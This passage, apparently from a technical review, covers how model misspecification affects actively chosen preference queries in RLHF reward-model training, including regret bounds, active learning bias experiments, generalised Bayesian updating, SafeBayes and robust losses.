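With double Thompson sampling, the loop returns when the learner is nearly certain, because the rule then compares the highest-scoring answer with a random one. In an example with three answers, model 1 scores A, B and C at 1, 0 and −1, and model 2 scores them at 0, 1 and −1.

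| Comparison | Model 1 predicts | Model 2 predicts | People choose | Drift towards model 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 73% | 27% | 52% | +0.04 |
| A over C | 88% | 73% | 90% | +0.09 |
| B over C | 73% | 88% | 90% | −0.09 |

When the learner is nearly certain of model 2, about half its questions compare B with A and half compare B with C. The average drift is then about −0.02, which makes it more certain of model 2. When it is nearly certain of model 1, the drift is about +0.06, which makes it more certain of model 1. Double Thompson sampling can therefore settle on either answer, including B, although 52% of people prefer A. It can settle on B because model 2 correctly predicts that people strongly prefer B to C, which is irrelevant to the choice between A and B. In the three-answer example with lengths, the random comparisons instead pushed the learner back from both extremes.

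### The cost of a small error

The classification shows which way a learner will go, but not how much it can lose when its model is nearly right. Regret bounds for misspecified bandits give a limit on that loss, usually in terms of a single number ε that measures the misfit. *No-Regret Linear Bandits beyond Realizability* (2023) defines a class of reward functions as having ε-uniform misspecification if some function in the class is within ε of the true mean reward for every action.

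The standard case is the linear bandit, in which the learner predicts the reward as a weighted sum of d features. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, prove that, for a certain algorithm with k actions and n rounds,

regret ≤ C × [√(d n log(nk)) + ε n √d log(n)],

where C is a constant. The first term is the cost of learning, and its average per round shrinks towards zero. The second is the cost of the misfit, and it does not shrink. Leaving aside C and the logarithm, it amounts to ε√d per round. With ε = 0.01 and 100 features, that is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, or ten times the model's largest error.

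Without its logarithm, the learning term is also about 0.1 per round after 10,000 rounds. After a million rounds, it has fallen to 0.01, while the misfit term is still 0.1. From then on, more data helps little compared with a better model.

The theorem assumes a finite number of actions, mean rewards that differ by at most 1, and independent noise without heavy tails. It applies to phased elimination, not Thompson sampling. In each phase, the algorithm spreads its choices over the remaining actions to keep the largest prediction error small, then discards those that look clearly worse. Lattimore and colleagues show that the bound is tight apart from logarithmic factors when the number of actions is comparable to the number of rounds.

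Errors grow by a factor of √d because the learner has to extrapolate from the actions it tries to those it doesn't, and small errors in the tried actions can add up in a prediction. For a version of the problem without noise, Lattimore and colleagues prove that trying at most 4d log log d + 16 well-chosen actions is enough to find an action within about 2ε(1 + √(2d)) of the best. With the same ε and d, the learner needs about 630 actions and ends up about 0.3 short of the best, however many actions exist.

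Getting much more accuracy can take an extremely large number of tries. With many features, a huge number of actions can be described so that a linear model can score any one of them highly and all the others close to zero. If the true reward is 1 for one action and 0 for the rest, the linear model is only slightly wrong, but it barely helps find the good action. In the same example, getting to just over 0.01 from the best would take more than 100,000 tries for some sets of features.

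These worst-case results apply to a learner that must choose well among all the actions. Lattimore and colleagues contrast this with ordinary prediction, where the test cases come from the same distribution as the training data and the average squared error is of order d/n + ε². In that setting, the number of features d does not multiply the misfit ε. This favors random querying, but only while the reward model scores answers like those in the comparisons.

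The bound quickly becomes useless as reward models get larger. With the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B, √d is 64, so an error of 0.01 could lead to a loss of 0.64 per round on a scale from 0 to 1. The bound is also uninformative for the cycling and lock-in examples, where even the better candidate is off by 0.8 on one action.

Other algorithms have similar guarantees. Ghosh and colleagues (2017), who first studied this problem for a fixed set of actions, proposed an algorithm that can stop using the linear model and learn about each action separately. *No-Regret Linear Bandits beyond Realizability* reports that this algorithm's regret is of order min(√K, d) × √T, for K actions and T rounds. Learning about each action separately avoids the misfit but is impractical for language models.

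Foster and Rakhlin (2020) studied bandits in which a new context arrives each round, as a new prompt does in RLHF. Their algorithm, SquareCB, assumes a separate procedure that fits the rewards by regression. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (2023) lists it among the methods whose regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds when the model is wrong.

Bogunovic and Krause (2021) extended the analysis to Gaussian processes, which put a prior over functions and can represent curves as well as straight lines. For the linear version, *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) reports regret of order d√T + εT√d, up to logarithmic factors, so the misfit again adds regret of order ε√d per round.

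A uniform ε is crude because it sets the same limit on errors about terrible actions as on errors about the best one. Gap-adjusted misspecification allows larger errors for actions that are further from the best. If the model is accurate enough for actions close to the best, the average regret can fall to zero even though the model is wrong. Similarly, the length-counting model was harmless when people's liking for longer answers levelled off.

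### Starting from a wrong prior

A learner can also go wrong when its class contains the truth but its prior gives the truth too little probability. Enough data normally corrects a bad prior, but a learner that chooses its own data may be slow to collect it. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (Cai, Namkoong and colleagues, 2024) describes how mistaken beliefs lead to actions that rarely produce evidence against them. It cites Simchowitz and colleagues (2021), who show that the worst-case regret of Thompson sampling with a wrong prior can grow with the square of the number of rounds. Doubling the length of a run could therefore quadruple the regret at first. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, quadratic growth cannot continue indefinitely, because total regret cannot exceed the number of rounds.

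Cai and colleagues prove a milder result for the average case. They consider an organisation that faces many similar tasks, such as recommending each day's news articles, and trains a model on past tasks to predict the next outcome. In a new task, the system uses this model to generate all the outcomes it has not seen and takes the action that would be best if those outcomes were real. When the predictions are exactly right, this amounts to Thompson sampling, and the average regret over T rounds is at most √(K ln K / (2T)) for K actions. For ten actions and 1,000 rounds, that is about 0.11.

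When the predictions are imperfect, their error on past data bounds the additional regret. Total regret then grows at worst in proportion to T, not to its square. The theorem assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the set of actions is finite. It also assumes that new tasks come from the distribution it averages over, and that the order of outcomes within a task carries no information. The prediction model can be wrong in any way.

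The two results differ because one concerns the worst task and the other the average task. The average is the relevant measure for a developer who wants good answers to ordinary prompts. It is less reassuring for rare prompts where a mistake would be serious, because the average loss can be low even when the prior is very bad for those prompts.

### Staying close to a reference model

RLHF usually does not maximise the reward model's score outright. It subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original language model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, prove a regret bound for this objective. With high probability, after T rounds,

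regret is of order η × [log(NT/δ) × D + Tζ²].

Here η sets how freely the policy can move, and a larger η means a weaker penalty. N is the number of candidate reward functions, δ is the chance that the bound fails, and D measures how hard the class is to learn. The misfit ζ is the best candidate's largest error over all prompts and answers, so it plays the same role as ε.

The misfit now adds a loss of ηζ² per round, with no factor for the number of features. With ζ = 0.01 and η = 10, this is 0.001, apart from a constant. The error is squared because a small error in the scores changes the policy only slightly, and a slight change near the best policy loses very little. Suppose answers A and B have true rewards of 0.51 and 0.50, but the reward model reverses them, and the original language model writes both equally often. A learner that only maximises the score always chooses B and loses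 0.01. With η = 10, the best regularised policy chooses A 52.5% of the time, and the learner's policy chooses it 47.5% of the time. The loss, including the penalty, is about 0.0005.

This guarantee is better than ε√d per round, but it compares the learner with the best regularised policy, which is an easier target than the best answer. A larger η brings the two targets closer together but increases the bound. The theorem assumes a finite class of reward functions, rewards between 0 and 1, noise without heavy tails, and a known value of ζ. The algorithm is optimistic, adding a bonus to the score of any answer it is uncertain about, whereas Thompson sampling relies on random draws.

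The requirement for a small ζ is hard to meet because it covers every answer the language model could write. If a reward model is accurate on ordinary answers but badly wrong about some strange text, ζ is large. Hong, Wang and colleagues also warn that regularisation alone can fail when a reward model has occasional extreme errors.

### From numerical rewards to comparisons

The results differ in the feedback they cover as well as in what they assume about the model.

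| Result | Feedback | Does the class have to contain the truth? | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | Numerical rewards | No | Thompson sampling with one draw |
| Esponda and Pouzo | Any outcome from a finite set | No | The best action given current beliefs |
| Lattimore and colleagues | Numerical rewards | No, but it must come within ε | Phased elimination |
| Cai and colleagues | Outcomes that determine a numerical reward | No, but prediction errors add to the regret | Thompson sampling by generating outcomes |
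| Hong, Wang and colleagues | Numerical rewards | No, but it must come within ζ | Optimism with a penalty |
| Feng and Fu | Comparisons | Yes | Thompson sampling |

The only regret bound for comparisons in this table assumes a correct class. Hong, Wang and colleagues name preference feedback as a direction for future work. Esponda and Pouzo's definition is broad enough to treat a person's vote as an outcome. However, their main analysis assumes that learners can also observe their own payoffs, which a learner comparing two answers cannot do.

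The bounds for numerical rewards can be applied to votes if the learner chooses only one of the two answers and the other always comes from the same fixed distribution, such as the original language model. A win counts as a reward of 1 and a loss as 0, so an answer's mean reward is its win rate. If the win rates are within ε of a linear function of the features, the theorem of Lattimore and colleagues applies directly to their algorithm. The best answer is then the one with the highest average win rate. When the opponents are equally likely, this is the Borda winner, with all its drawbacks when raters disagree. Because the learner can't choose the opponent, it also can't make the direct comparisons between leading answers that double Thompson sampling was designed to make.

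## Measuring the cost against random questions

Regret bounds describe the worst case, which may be much worse than a typical collection. Researchers can measure the actual loss in performance by training one copy of a learner on questions it selects and another on the same number of random questions, then testing both on questions from the distribution where the model will be used. When the model class cannot represent people's preferences, the copy trained on selected questions can perform worse.

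### A measure of the extra error

Sloman and colleagues measure this effect with a quantity they call active learning bias:

active learning bias = (expected loss after selected questions ÷ expected loss of the best-fitting model) − 1.

The loss is the logarithmic penalty used to train reward models. Both expectations are over the target distribution, which also determines the best-fitting model. With enough random questions, training converges to that model.

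In the three-answer example, suppose the reward model will be used equally often on all three pairs. The best θ is then 0, with an expected loss of 0.693, the same as for tossing a coin. If 90% of the learner's questions compare medium with short and 10% compare long with medium, θ is 0.78 and the loss rises to 0.834, an active learning bias of about 20%.

If the learner only requests comparisons between the short and long answers, θ returns to 0 and the bias is zero, even though the learner collects no data showing that people like the medium answer. The measure includes the extra error caused by the choice of questions but not the error caused by the limits of the model class. A value near zero is therefore reassuring only if the best-fitting model in that class is acceptable.

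### Fitting a line to a curve

In the main experiment by Sloman and colleagues, the truth was a randomly generated quadratic curve over inputs from 0 to 100, plus noise with a standard deviation of 100. Three learners fitted a straight line, a quadratic and a cubic. Each observed the curve at 100 inputs, chosen either at random or by expected information gain, and the researchers repeated this 1,000 times. For the quadratic and cubic learners, whose model classes contain the truth, inputs chosen by information gain reduced the loss faster than random inputs but led to the same final loss. For the straight-line learner, they led to a higher final loss than random inputs did.

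The line does badly because of where its questions fall. In this kind of regression,

expected information gain = ½ ln(1 + v/σ²),

where v is the posterior variance of the predicted mean at an input and σ² is the assumed variance of the noise. For a straight line, v is largest at the ends of the range, so the learner mostly asks there. Suppose the true curve is y = x² between 0 and 1, and half the questions go to each end. The fitted line is y = x, which has an average squared error of 0.033. The line that fits the whole range best is y = x − 1/6, with an error of 0.0056, a sixth as much. If the truth really were a straight line, asking only at the ends would be the most efficient plan.

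Since v does not depend on the answers, the learner could choose all its questions in advance, and they would be the same whether the truth was nearly straight or strongly curved. Sloman and colleagues still found more bias when the truth was further from the best-fitting line. A worse choice of questions cannot explain this, so the same skewed sample must cause more bias when the class fits worse. In preference learning, the next question does depend on earlier answers, which can add to the problem.

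Sugiyama's *Active Learning for Misspecified Models* (2005) had already shown how steeply an active method's error can rise when the model is wrong. The true function was a quadratic plus a cubic term of adjustable size, but the learner fitted only a quadratic to 100 noisy points. A standard active method chose how widely to spread the points, assuming the quadratic was correct. The table gives the average squared error in thousandths.

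| Size of the cubic term | Selected points | Random points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (class correct) | 1.34 | 2.60 |
| 0.04 (slight misfit) | 3.27 | 2.62 |
| 0.5 (clear misfit) | 303 | 6.87 |

With a cubic term of 0.04, the curve looks almost the same as a pure quadratic, but selection already does worse than random choice. With a term of 0.5, its error is 44 times that of random choice, probably because it spreads its points widely and many land where the cubic term is large. The differences are much smaller on eight practical datasets, where the standard method's error ranges from 12% lower than random choice's to 26% higher. It clearly beats random choice on three of the datasets and is level or worse on the other five.

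Sugiyama's analysis separates two sources of error. The error from noise in the answers shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of answers, and good selection reduces it. The error from the misfit does not shrink as n grows if the questions are unrepresentative. This error is negligible only if the misfit is small compared with 1/√n, so collecting a hundred times as many answers makes the tolerable misfit ten times smaller.

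This suggests that selected points can be better than random ones when there are few answers but worse when there are many. For the slight misfit in the table, if the noise part of each error falls as 1/n and the rest stays fixed, selected points would be better up to about 65 answers and random points after that.

*Active learning for misspecified generalized linear models* (Bach, 2006) extends the theory to a family of models that includes logistic regression. Bach proves that selective sampling generally leaves an error that more data does not remove, unless the model class is correct or the learner reweights the answers to match the target distribution. For a wrong model class, the proof assumes that each question is chosen independently of earlier answers. In practice, questions depend on the current estimate, and the proof covers that case only when the model class is correct.

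### Choosing gambles

Sloman and colleagues' gambling simulations tested the effect on choices. Each question offers a gamble with a chance p of winning G dollars and otherwise losing L, and declining pays nothing. The learner can ask about 200 randomly generated gambles and has to predict choices on all of them. It assumes a simple form of expected utility theory, in which

value of the gamble = p × G^α − (1 − p) × L^α,

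and the chance of accepting is the logistic function of this value. Only α is unknown. The simulated people instead follow prospect theory, a psychological account of risky choice by Tversky and Kahneman. They distort probabilities and give losses between one and two times the weight of gains.

Over 100 questions and 1,000 simulations, choosing questions by expected information gain led to systematically worse predictions than choosing them at random. The gap was generally larger when expected utility theory fitted the simulated person less well, though this relationship was weaker than in the regression.

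Such a rule can miss useful questions, such as whether someone would accept a bet with a 50% chance of winning $10 and a 50% chance of losing $10. The two terms in the formula cancel for every α, so the model always predicts a 50% chance of accepting. The expected information gain is therefore exactly zero, and the rule ranks this bet last. But someone who follows prospect theory, with α and the probability-distortion parameter both at 0.5 and losses weighted 1.5 times, accepts only about 33% of the time. Asking about the bet would therefore reveal the extra weight on losses.

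### Assuming that answers are noisier

In the regression, the bias disappeared when the learner assumed noise with a standard deviation of 1,000, ten times the true value. The change could have worked by altering which questions were selected or by widening the predictions. To test which, Sloman and colleagues kept the questions selected under the original assumption and changed only the noise level used in fitting. The bias fell by nearly the same amount, so the wider predictions account for almost all of the improvement.

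With the gambles, the bias also shrank when the learner assumed noisier choices. In a third experiment, the learner fitted a straight line inside a logistic function when the true relationship was quadratic. There the bias shrank as the assumed noise grew, but it never disappeared.

Raising σ may help less than it seems to. If a prediction misses by e, the loss includes a penalty of e²/(2σ²), so raising σ from 100 to 1,000 divides the penalty by 100. A miss of 100 then adds 0.005 to the loss instead of 0.5. But the fitted line hardly changes when the questions are the same and the prior is weak. It could be as badly placed as before, even though its errors now barely affect the loss. The placement still matters for a learner that has to recommend the best answer.

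Suppose a developer builds a Bradley–Terry reward model on the assumption that choices are ten times less sensitive to scores than they really are. Training can compensate by multiplying all the score differences by ten, which gives the same predictions. The assumption therefore matters only if a prior or a training penalty keeps the scores small.

### Simulated moral choices

Sloman and colleagues' gambling learner had a single parameter. Keswani and colleagues studied learners with 3 to 15 features, using simulated moral choices modelled on questions such as which of two patients should get a kidney. Each learner fitted a weighted sum of the features to between 5 and 50 comparisons. The researchers measured how accurately it predicted the person's choices on 1,000 new comparisons, and averaged the results over 50 simulated people.

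The experiments compared two active rules with random querying. One rule picks the pair whose answer is most uncertain under the current estimate, and the other uses expected information gain. When people used a fixed weighted sum and answered without noise, both rules beat random querying in every case. Three kinds of model misfit reduced this advantage.

| Misfit | Example | Where selection helped | Where the advantage faded |
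|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-shaped preferences | Being over 50 matters, but the exact age does not | Expected information gain led slightly after 30 comparisons when there were many features | With few features, both rules were level with random querying or worse |
| Missing interactions | Dependents count for more if the patient is young | Both rules led when interactions were much fewer than features | The more interactions, the lower the accuracy |
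| Missing features | The person uses a fact that the learner cannot see | Both rules led when few features were missing | The lead shrank as more went missing |

Keswani and colleagues mostly found that a large misfit made selection useless, whereas Sloman and colleagues found it made selection harmful. Sugiyama's analysis probably explains the difference. A learner with one parameter can estimate it well from a few dozen answers, after which almost all the remaining error comes from the misfit. A learner with 15 weights and 50 comparisons still has a lot of ordinary estimation error, which selection can reduce. The studies also used different scores, and counting correct predictions does not penalize overconfidence the way logarithmic loss does.

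The noise experiments are at least as relevant to reward models. Keswani and colleagues first added random noise to the difference in utility between the two options. Expected information gain kept its advantage even when the noise was strong, and at one fairly high noise level it was ahead after only 20 comparisons. When they then had the simulated person draw new feature weights for every comparison, expected information gain did no better than random querying at almost any noise level.

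A person who draws new weights for each question produces the same data as a pool of raters with different weights who each answer one question, so the second experiment is a small test of pooling. It also shows why the usual choice rule fails. If two options differ twice as much on every feature, the average difference in utility doubles, but so does its spread across raters. The answer is therefore no more reliable, though a Bradley–Terry model would predict that it is. This fits Zhou and Biyik's suspicion that differences between raters caused their active rules to lose their advantage with human answers.

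The clearest harm came when preferences changed partway through the session. With five features, expected information gain overtook random querying again within about 20 comparisons of the change. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 comparisons, both active rules often stayed level with random querying or fell below it for the rest of the session. They were still choosing questions using answers that no longer described the person's preferences.

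All these people were simulated, and the largest misfits may be unrealistic. But Keswani and colleagues cite a study of real people's choices about kidney allocation, in which participants departed from their usual answer 10 to 18% of the time on some repeated questions.

### When the bias helps a neural network

Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021) make the case for ignoring active learning bias in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*. They study a slightly different quantity, the gap between the average loss on selected training examples and the average loss on the target distribution. Training minimises the first, but the developer cares about the second. Researchers seldom correct for this. Of the 15 most-cited papers that followed up a well-known method for selecting images, only two mentioned the bias and neither addressed it.

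Farquhar and colleagues derived weights that remove the gap, and trained models on selected examples with and without them. The weights clearly improved linear regression. For neural networks with about 80,000 parameters that classified handwritten digits, the weights removed the bias but made the results slightly worse. In variations on the experiment, including one with pictures of clothing, results with the weights were similar to or slightly worse than results without them.

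This happens because the networks also overfit. Overfitting makes the training loss too low, while selecting hard examples makes it too high, so the errors partly cancel. For example, if overfitting lowers the loss by 0.3 and selection raises it by 0.2, the loss is 0.1 too low. Correcting only for selection leaves it 0.3 too low. A linear model hardly overfits, so overfitting does not offset its bias from selection.

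This result is good evidence against routinely correcting for selection in flexible networks. It does not show that selected examples beat random ones, because every model in the comparison learned from selected examples. The cancellation depends on overfitting, and Farquhar and colleagues expect correction to be more useful when models overfit less. A reward model trained on hundreds of thousands of comparisons may overfit much less than a network trained on a small set of images.

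### Questions the model cannot learn from

An uncertainty-based rule can also waste questions on things the model will never learn. Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues found this in visual question answering, where a model answers questions about pictures (*Mind Your Outliers!*, 2021). They tested eight active learning methods with five models on four datasets, the largest with 943,000 training examples. No method consistently beat random selection, and some did worse.

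To find out why, they trained a model on all the available data and tracked its confidence in each correct answer during training. On 25 to 30% of the examples, its confidence stayed low throughout. Many of these examples required reading text in the picture or outside knowledge, such as the meaning of a symbol on a car. Others were ambiguous, such as "what is on the shelf?" when the shelf held several things. Few were labelling mistakes.

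The active methods picked a large share of these examples early on and turned to easier ones only when the supply ran low. When Karamcheti and colleagues removed half the pool, mostly such examples, the active methods needed only a half to a third as much data as random selection. Removing a quarter of the pool gave a smaller gain, and removing a tenth gave less still. This is strong evidence that the examples were the cause, but removing them is not yet a remedy, because identifying them required labels for the whole pool.

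The behaviour looks like the opposite of the three-answer example, where the learner avoids the comparison it cannot represent. The difference probably lies in the posterior. With an exact posterior over one parameter, uncertainty shrinks with every answer, even when the class is wrong. Approximate posteriors for large networks may remain uncertain about inputs that the network handles badly. One of the rules that Karamcheti and colleagues tested chose examples on which randomly thinned copies of a network disagreed, and it also preferentially selected the unlearnable examples.

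The same problem could arise when a reward model compares two long proofs, one of which contains a subtle mistake. If the model cannot check proofs, its ensemble members may keep disagreeing about such pairs no matter how many answers they are trained on. A rule that maximises variance would then use people's time on proofs and neglect comparisons the model could learn from.

### What carries over to language models

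None of these experiments on wrong model classes used a language model, and the main language-model studies of query rules did not control the degree of misfit. Liu, Chen and colleagues varied the size of the language model, but size affects much more than how well the class fits. The null results that Oh and colleagues found with online DPO could equally be due to the query rule or to misfit.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) reports a more favourable result for a new rule that selects comparisons to train Bradley–Terry reward models. The rule consistently improved on existing baselines, both in the reward model's accuracy and in its choice of the best of several answers. The tests included real preference datasets, which presumably contain some misfit, so selection can still help when the misfit is realistic, though how much these datasets contain is unknown.

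Bach's result carries over most directly, because many reward models amount to logistic regression on the features of a frozen language model. The size of the effect is much harder to transfer, because Sugiyama's learner could place its questions far outside the range that mattered, whereas a query rule for language models normally chooses among answers the model has written. With 16 candidate answers there are 120 pairs, so no kind of comparison can come up more than 120 times as often as it would under random querying.

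There is no such limit on how rarely a comparison comes up, and neglecting one can substantially increase error. Tang and colleagues prove an error bound in which the effect of the misfit is multiplied by the largest ratio of a question's share in use to its share in training. If a type of comparison makes up 10% of use but 0.1% of the training questions, that factor is at least 100. The bound is only an upper limit on the error, and in two of their three simulated tasks with a wrong model class, the rule with the lowest error asked the least representative questions.

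The mix of topics should matter less for a large network that reads the whole text than for a straight line, because answers on one topic have less effect on the network's predictions about another. But when raters with different preferences share one score, more capacity does not remove the misfit, and large collections leave little ordinary error for selection to reduce. Most plausibly, selected questions give better results at first and random ones catch up as answers accumulate. It is unknown whether this takes a thousand comparisons or ten million.

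Researchers could test this with simulated raters like those of Dwaracherla and colleagues. They would add a second group, whose choices come from a different reward model, and vary that group's share from 0 to 50%. For each share, they would train one reward model on selected pairs and another on random pairs, and test both on random pairs after every few thousand answers. If Sugiyama's analysis applies at this scale, random querying should overtake selection after fewer answers as the mixed preferences become harder for a single score to fit.

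## Changing how answers update the model

When a misspecified learner does worse with selected questions than with random ones, a developer can keep the questions and change how strongly each answer moves the model. Sloman and colleagues in effect tried this in their regression. With normal noise, assuming ten times the true standard deviation has the same effect on the posterior over curves as giving each answer a hundredth of its usual weight. Under a general theory of such updates, the developer can choose both the weight of an answer and the penalty for a bad prediction.

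### Updating through a loss

A posterior normally gives the probability that each θ is the true one. If no θ is true, it is unclear what those probabilities mean. In *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013) quote the statistician Goldstein's 1981 statement that "there is no obvious meaning for Bayesian analysis in this case".

One solution is to redefine the target as the value of θ with the smallest expected loss. The developer chooses the loss, which can be any measure of how badly a value of θ fits an observation. For example, if the loss is the absolute distance between θ and the observation, the target is the median, and the developer doesn't have to model the rest of the distribution.

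The learner then needs beliefs about where this target lies. Bissiri and colleagues judge each possible distribution of belief by the sum of two costs, its average loss on the data and its distance from the prior. They also require coherence, which means that updating on two observations together must give the same result as updating on one and then the other. They prove that, within a broad family of distance measures, only the Kullback–Leibler divergence satisfies this requirement. The distribution with the lowest total cost is then

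generalised posterior of θ ∝ prior of θ × exp(−η × total loss of θ).

The learning rate η sets the weight of the data against the prior. If the loss is the logarithmic penalty and η is 1, the formula is Bayes' rule. A vote that multiplies the odds between two models by 2.7 when η is 1 multiplies them by about 1.1 when η is 0.1, so it takes ten such votes to move the odds as far.

This justifies using ordinary Bayes to learn about the best-fitting parameter even when every model is wrong. Jewson points out that the justification holds only for someone who accepts the sum of the two losses as the right criterion. The justification also doesn't address how to choose questions, and the best-fitting parameter still changes with the mix of questions.

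### Speed and destination

The learning rate changes how fast beliefs narrow but not where they settle, which depends on the loss. In the earlier case, 70% of people prefer A and the only two candidates predict 60% and 40%. After 100 answers, the odds in favour of the 60% candidate were about 11 million to one. With a learning rate of 0.1, they are only about five to one, but they reach 11 million to one after 1,000 answers, so the learner still ends up certain of the same false model.

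Changing the loss can change which model the posterior converges on, but the new loss also has to be scaled. Multiplying a loss by ten leaves its minimum in the same place but makes the posterior much narrower. The scale of the logarithmic penalty is fixed because probabilities must add up to 1, but other losses have no natural scale. For predictions near 50%, for instance, squared error needs a learning rate (a multiplier on the loss) of 2 to narrow beliefs as fast as ordinary Bayes does. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) points out that a posterior can still be interpreted as probabilities only if the loss is calibrated against the prior.

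Bissiri and colleagues offer several ways to calibrate η without recommending one. The developer can decide how many observations the prior is worth, or choose η so that posterior intervals match confidence intervals. Another method sets the expected loss from a single observation equal to the expected loss from the prior. For squared error with a normal prior, this gives the weight ordinary Bayes would use, η = 1/(2σ²), where σ² is the noise variance.

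### A regression in which ordinary Bayes goes wrong

Collecting more data may not make up for a badly chosen learning rate. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found a case in which ordinary Bayes either never reaches the best approximation the model allows or takes far too long to reach it.

A fair coin toss determines how each data point is generated. On heads, x is a random number between −1 and 1, and y is noise around zero. On tails, both x and y are exactly zero. The learner considers polynomials in x of degree 0 to 50 and assumes that the noise has the same variance everywhere. The best prediction of y is always zero. The simplest polynomial in the class makes that prediction, and the prior gives that polynomial substantial weight. The learner is wrong only in assuming equal noise variance, because half the points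 have no noise.

With 100 points, the ordinary posterior predicts a wildly wiggling curve. As more data arrive, it shifts to polynomials of increasingly high degree. The points at zero cause this, even though they lie exactly on the right curve. When Grünwald and van Ommen left them out, ordinary Bayes performed very well with about half as much data. In a variant with a single large model, it eventually recovered but needed far more data than with a correct model.

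The problem comes from averaging. Each polynomial in the class assumes equal noise everywhere, but a mixture of many wiggly curves that agree at zero and disagree elsewhere gives predictions that are narrow at zero and wide elsewhere, which is close to the truth. Bayes' rule favors this mixture because its average predictions are good, even though each curve in it predicts y poorly. The averaged probabilities are still fine to use, but Thompson sampling acts on one draw at a time, so it would act on the poor curves.

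This doesn't contradict the convergence theorems of Berk and of Kleijn and van der Vaart, which require stronger conditions than the corresponding theorems for correct models. The evidence for the failure in regression comes from simulations, though Grünwald and Langford earlier proved a similar failure in a more artificial classification problem. Grünwald and van Ommen say that whether anything like this happens with real data needs further study. Preference collections do mix contested comparisons with ones on which everyone agrees, but the analogy is loose, because a Bradley–Terry model can represent agreement by a large difference in scores.

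### How SafeBayes chooses the learning rate

A learning rate of about 0.4 fixed the regression with 100 points. Grünwald and van Ommen found it with a method called SafeBayes, which works as follows:

1. List some learning rates to try, such as 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8.
2. For each one, go through the data in order. Before each observation, compute the generalised posterior from all the earlier ones.
3. Work out the penalty that a single model drawn from this posterior would receive on the next observation, averaged over the possible draws.
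4. Add up these penalties over the whole dataset, and keep the learning rate with the smallest total.

The method works because the third step averages the models' penalties. A more conventional approach would average their predictions first and then compute the penalty. Suppose half the posterior predicts 90% for answer A, the other half predicts 10%, and the person chooses A. The averaged prediction is 50%, which gives a penalty of 0.69, while the individual penalties of 0.11 and 2.30 average 1.20. If every model had predicted 50%, both calculations would give 0.69. SafeBayes therefore penalises a posterior that predicts well only by mixing models that disagree. When Grünwald and van Ommen chose the learning rate by the conventional calculation, they got values close to 1 and no improvement.

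In experiments with a wrong model, SafeBayes did much better than ordinary Bayes and also beat cross-validation. With a correct model, it did hardly worse than ordinary Bayes. In preference collection, though, SafeBayes would evaluate each learning rate on the next question the query rule chose, so it couldn't detect a misfit on comparisons that the rule avoids.

### Losses that tolerate odd answers

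The logarithmic penalty grows without limit as the predicted probability of an answer approaches zero, so a few surprising answers can move the fit a long way. Robust losses limit this influence. Jewson reviews several, including one based on the beta-divergence. For a choice to which the model gave probability p, that loss is

(p^(1+β) + (1 − p)^(1+β)) / (1 + β) − p^β / β,

where β is a positive number that the developer picks. As β approaches zero, the loss behaves like the logarithmic penalty, apart from a constant. At β = 1, it equals the squared error (1 − p)² minus one half. The calculation needs only the probabilities of the two possible choices, so this loss suits comparisons well.

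Suppose people choose by the Bradley–Terry formula with a true θ of 1, except that one rater in ten clicks at random. The answers differ by one unit of some feature in half the comparisons and by six units in the other half. When the difference is six, the model with θ = 1 predicts that only one person in 400 will choose the worse answer, but about one in 20 does. Each such choice carries a logarithmic penalty of about 6 at θ = 1, and minimizing the total penalty lowers the fitted θ to 0.53. Minimizing squared error, which cannot exceed 1 for a single choice, gives 0.85. Lowering the learning rate while keeping the logarithmic penalty would still lead to 0.53.

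This is an improvement only if the odd clicks are mistakes. If nobody clicked at random but 5% of raters sincerely held the opposite preference, the percentages would be the same, and a developer using the robust loss would be ignoring a minority. The developer can tell the two cases apart only with other information, such as repeated answers from the same rater.

Score matching is less suitable because it compares how steeply the model's log-probability rises or falls as the observation changes, and a choice between A and B has no values in between. It could work for ratings on a 100-point scale. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Barlas, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) also uses generalised posteriors to choose questions, and gives less weight to observations far from a central value. With this weighting, a rating three widths from the centre counts about a tenth as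 much as one at the centre.

Another loss for binary answers counts wrong predictions. According to Jewson, Jiang and Tanner (2008) proved that using this loss improves predictions from a misspecified logistic regression. In the three-answer example, though, the count depends only on the sign of θ, so it does not measure how strong a preference is.

None of these losses helps the three-answer learner. With the earlier mix of 90% medium against short and 10% long against medium, the beta-divergence loss gives the same θ as the logarithmic penalty, 0.78. So would any loss that is smallest on average when the prediction matches the observed frequency. When half the questions also compare short with long, squared error gives 0.15, which matches the logarithmic penalty to two decimal places. Robust losses help with rare answers to which the model assigns very low probability, but here 73% of people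 choose the answers that the model treats as unlikely.

### The sandwich covariance

Statisticians have a formula for how much a fitted parameter would really vary between datasets when the model is wrong. It uses two quantities. H is the average curvature of the loss at the best fit, which measures how sharply the data seem to pin down θ. J is the variance of the slope of the loss from one observation to the next, which measures how much the observations pull θ in different directions. For n independent observations,

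variance of the fitted θ ≈ (1/n) × H⁻¹ J H⁻¹.

With several parameters, H and J are matrices, and the variance formula becomes H⁻¹JH⁻¹/n, called the sandwich covariance because J sits between two copies of H⁻¹. An ordinary posterior has a variance of about H⁻¹/n, which matches the sandwich covariance when the model is correct, because J then equals H. With one parameter, a learning rate of H/J gives the generalised posterior the sandwich variance.

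This correction can be useful. Suppose 1,000 raters each compare a short answer with a long one on ten prompts, and half of them always choose the long one while the other half always choose the short one. The learner treats the 10,000 answers as independent and gives θ a standard deviation of 0.01. But ten answers from one rater carry no more information than one. If the study were repeated with new raters, the fitted θ would vary with a standard deviation of about 0.03. J is ten times H when computed rater by rater, so the right learning rate is 0.1.

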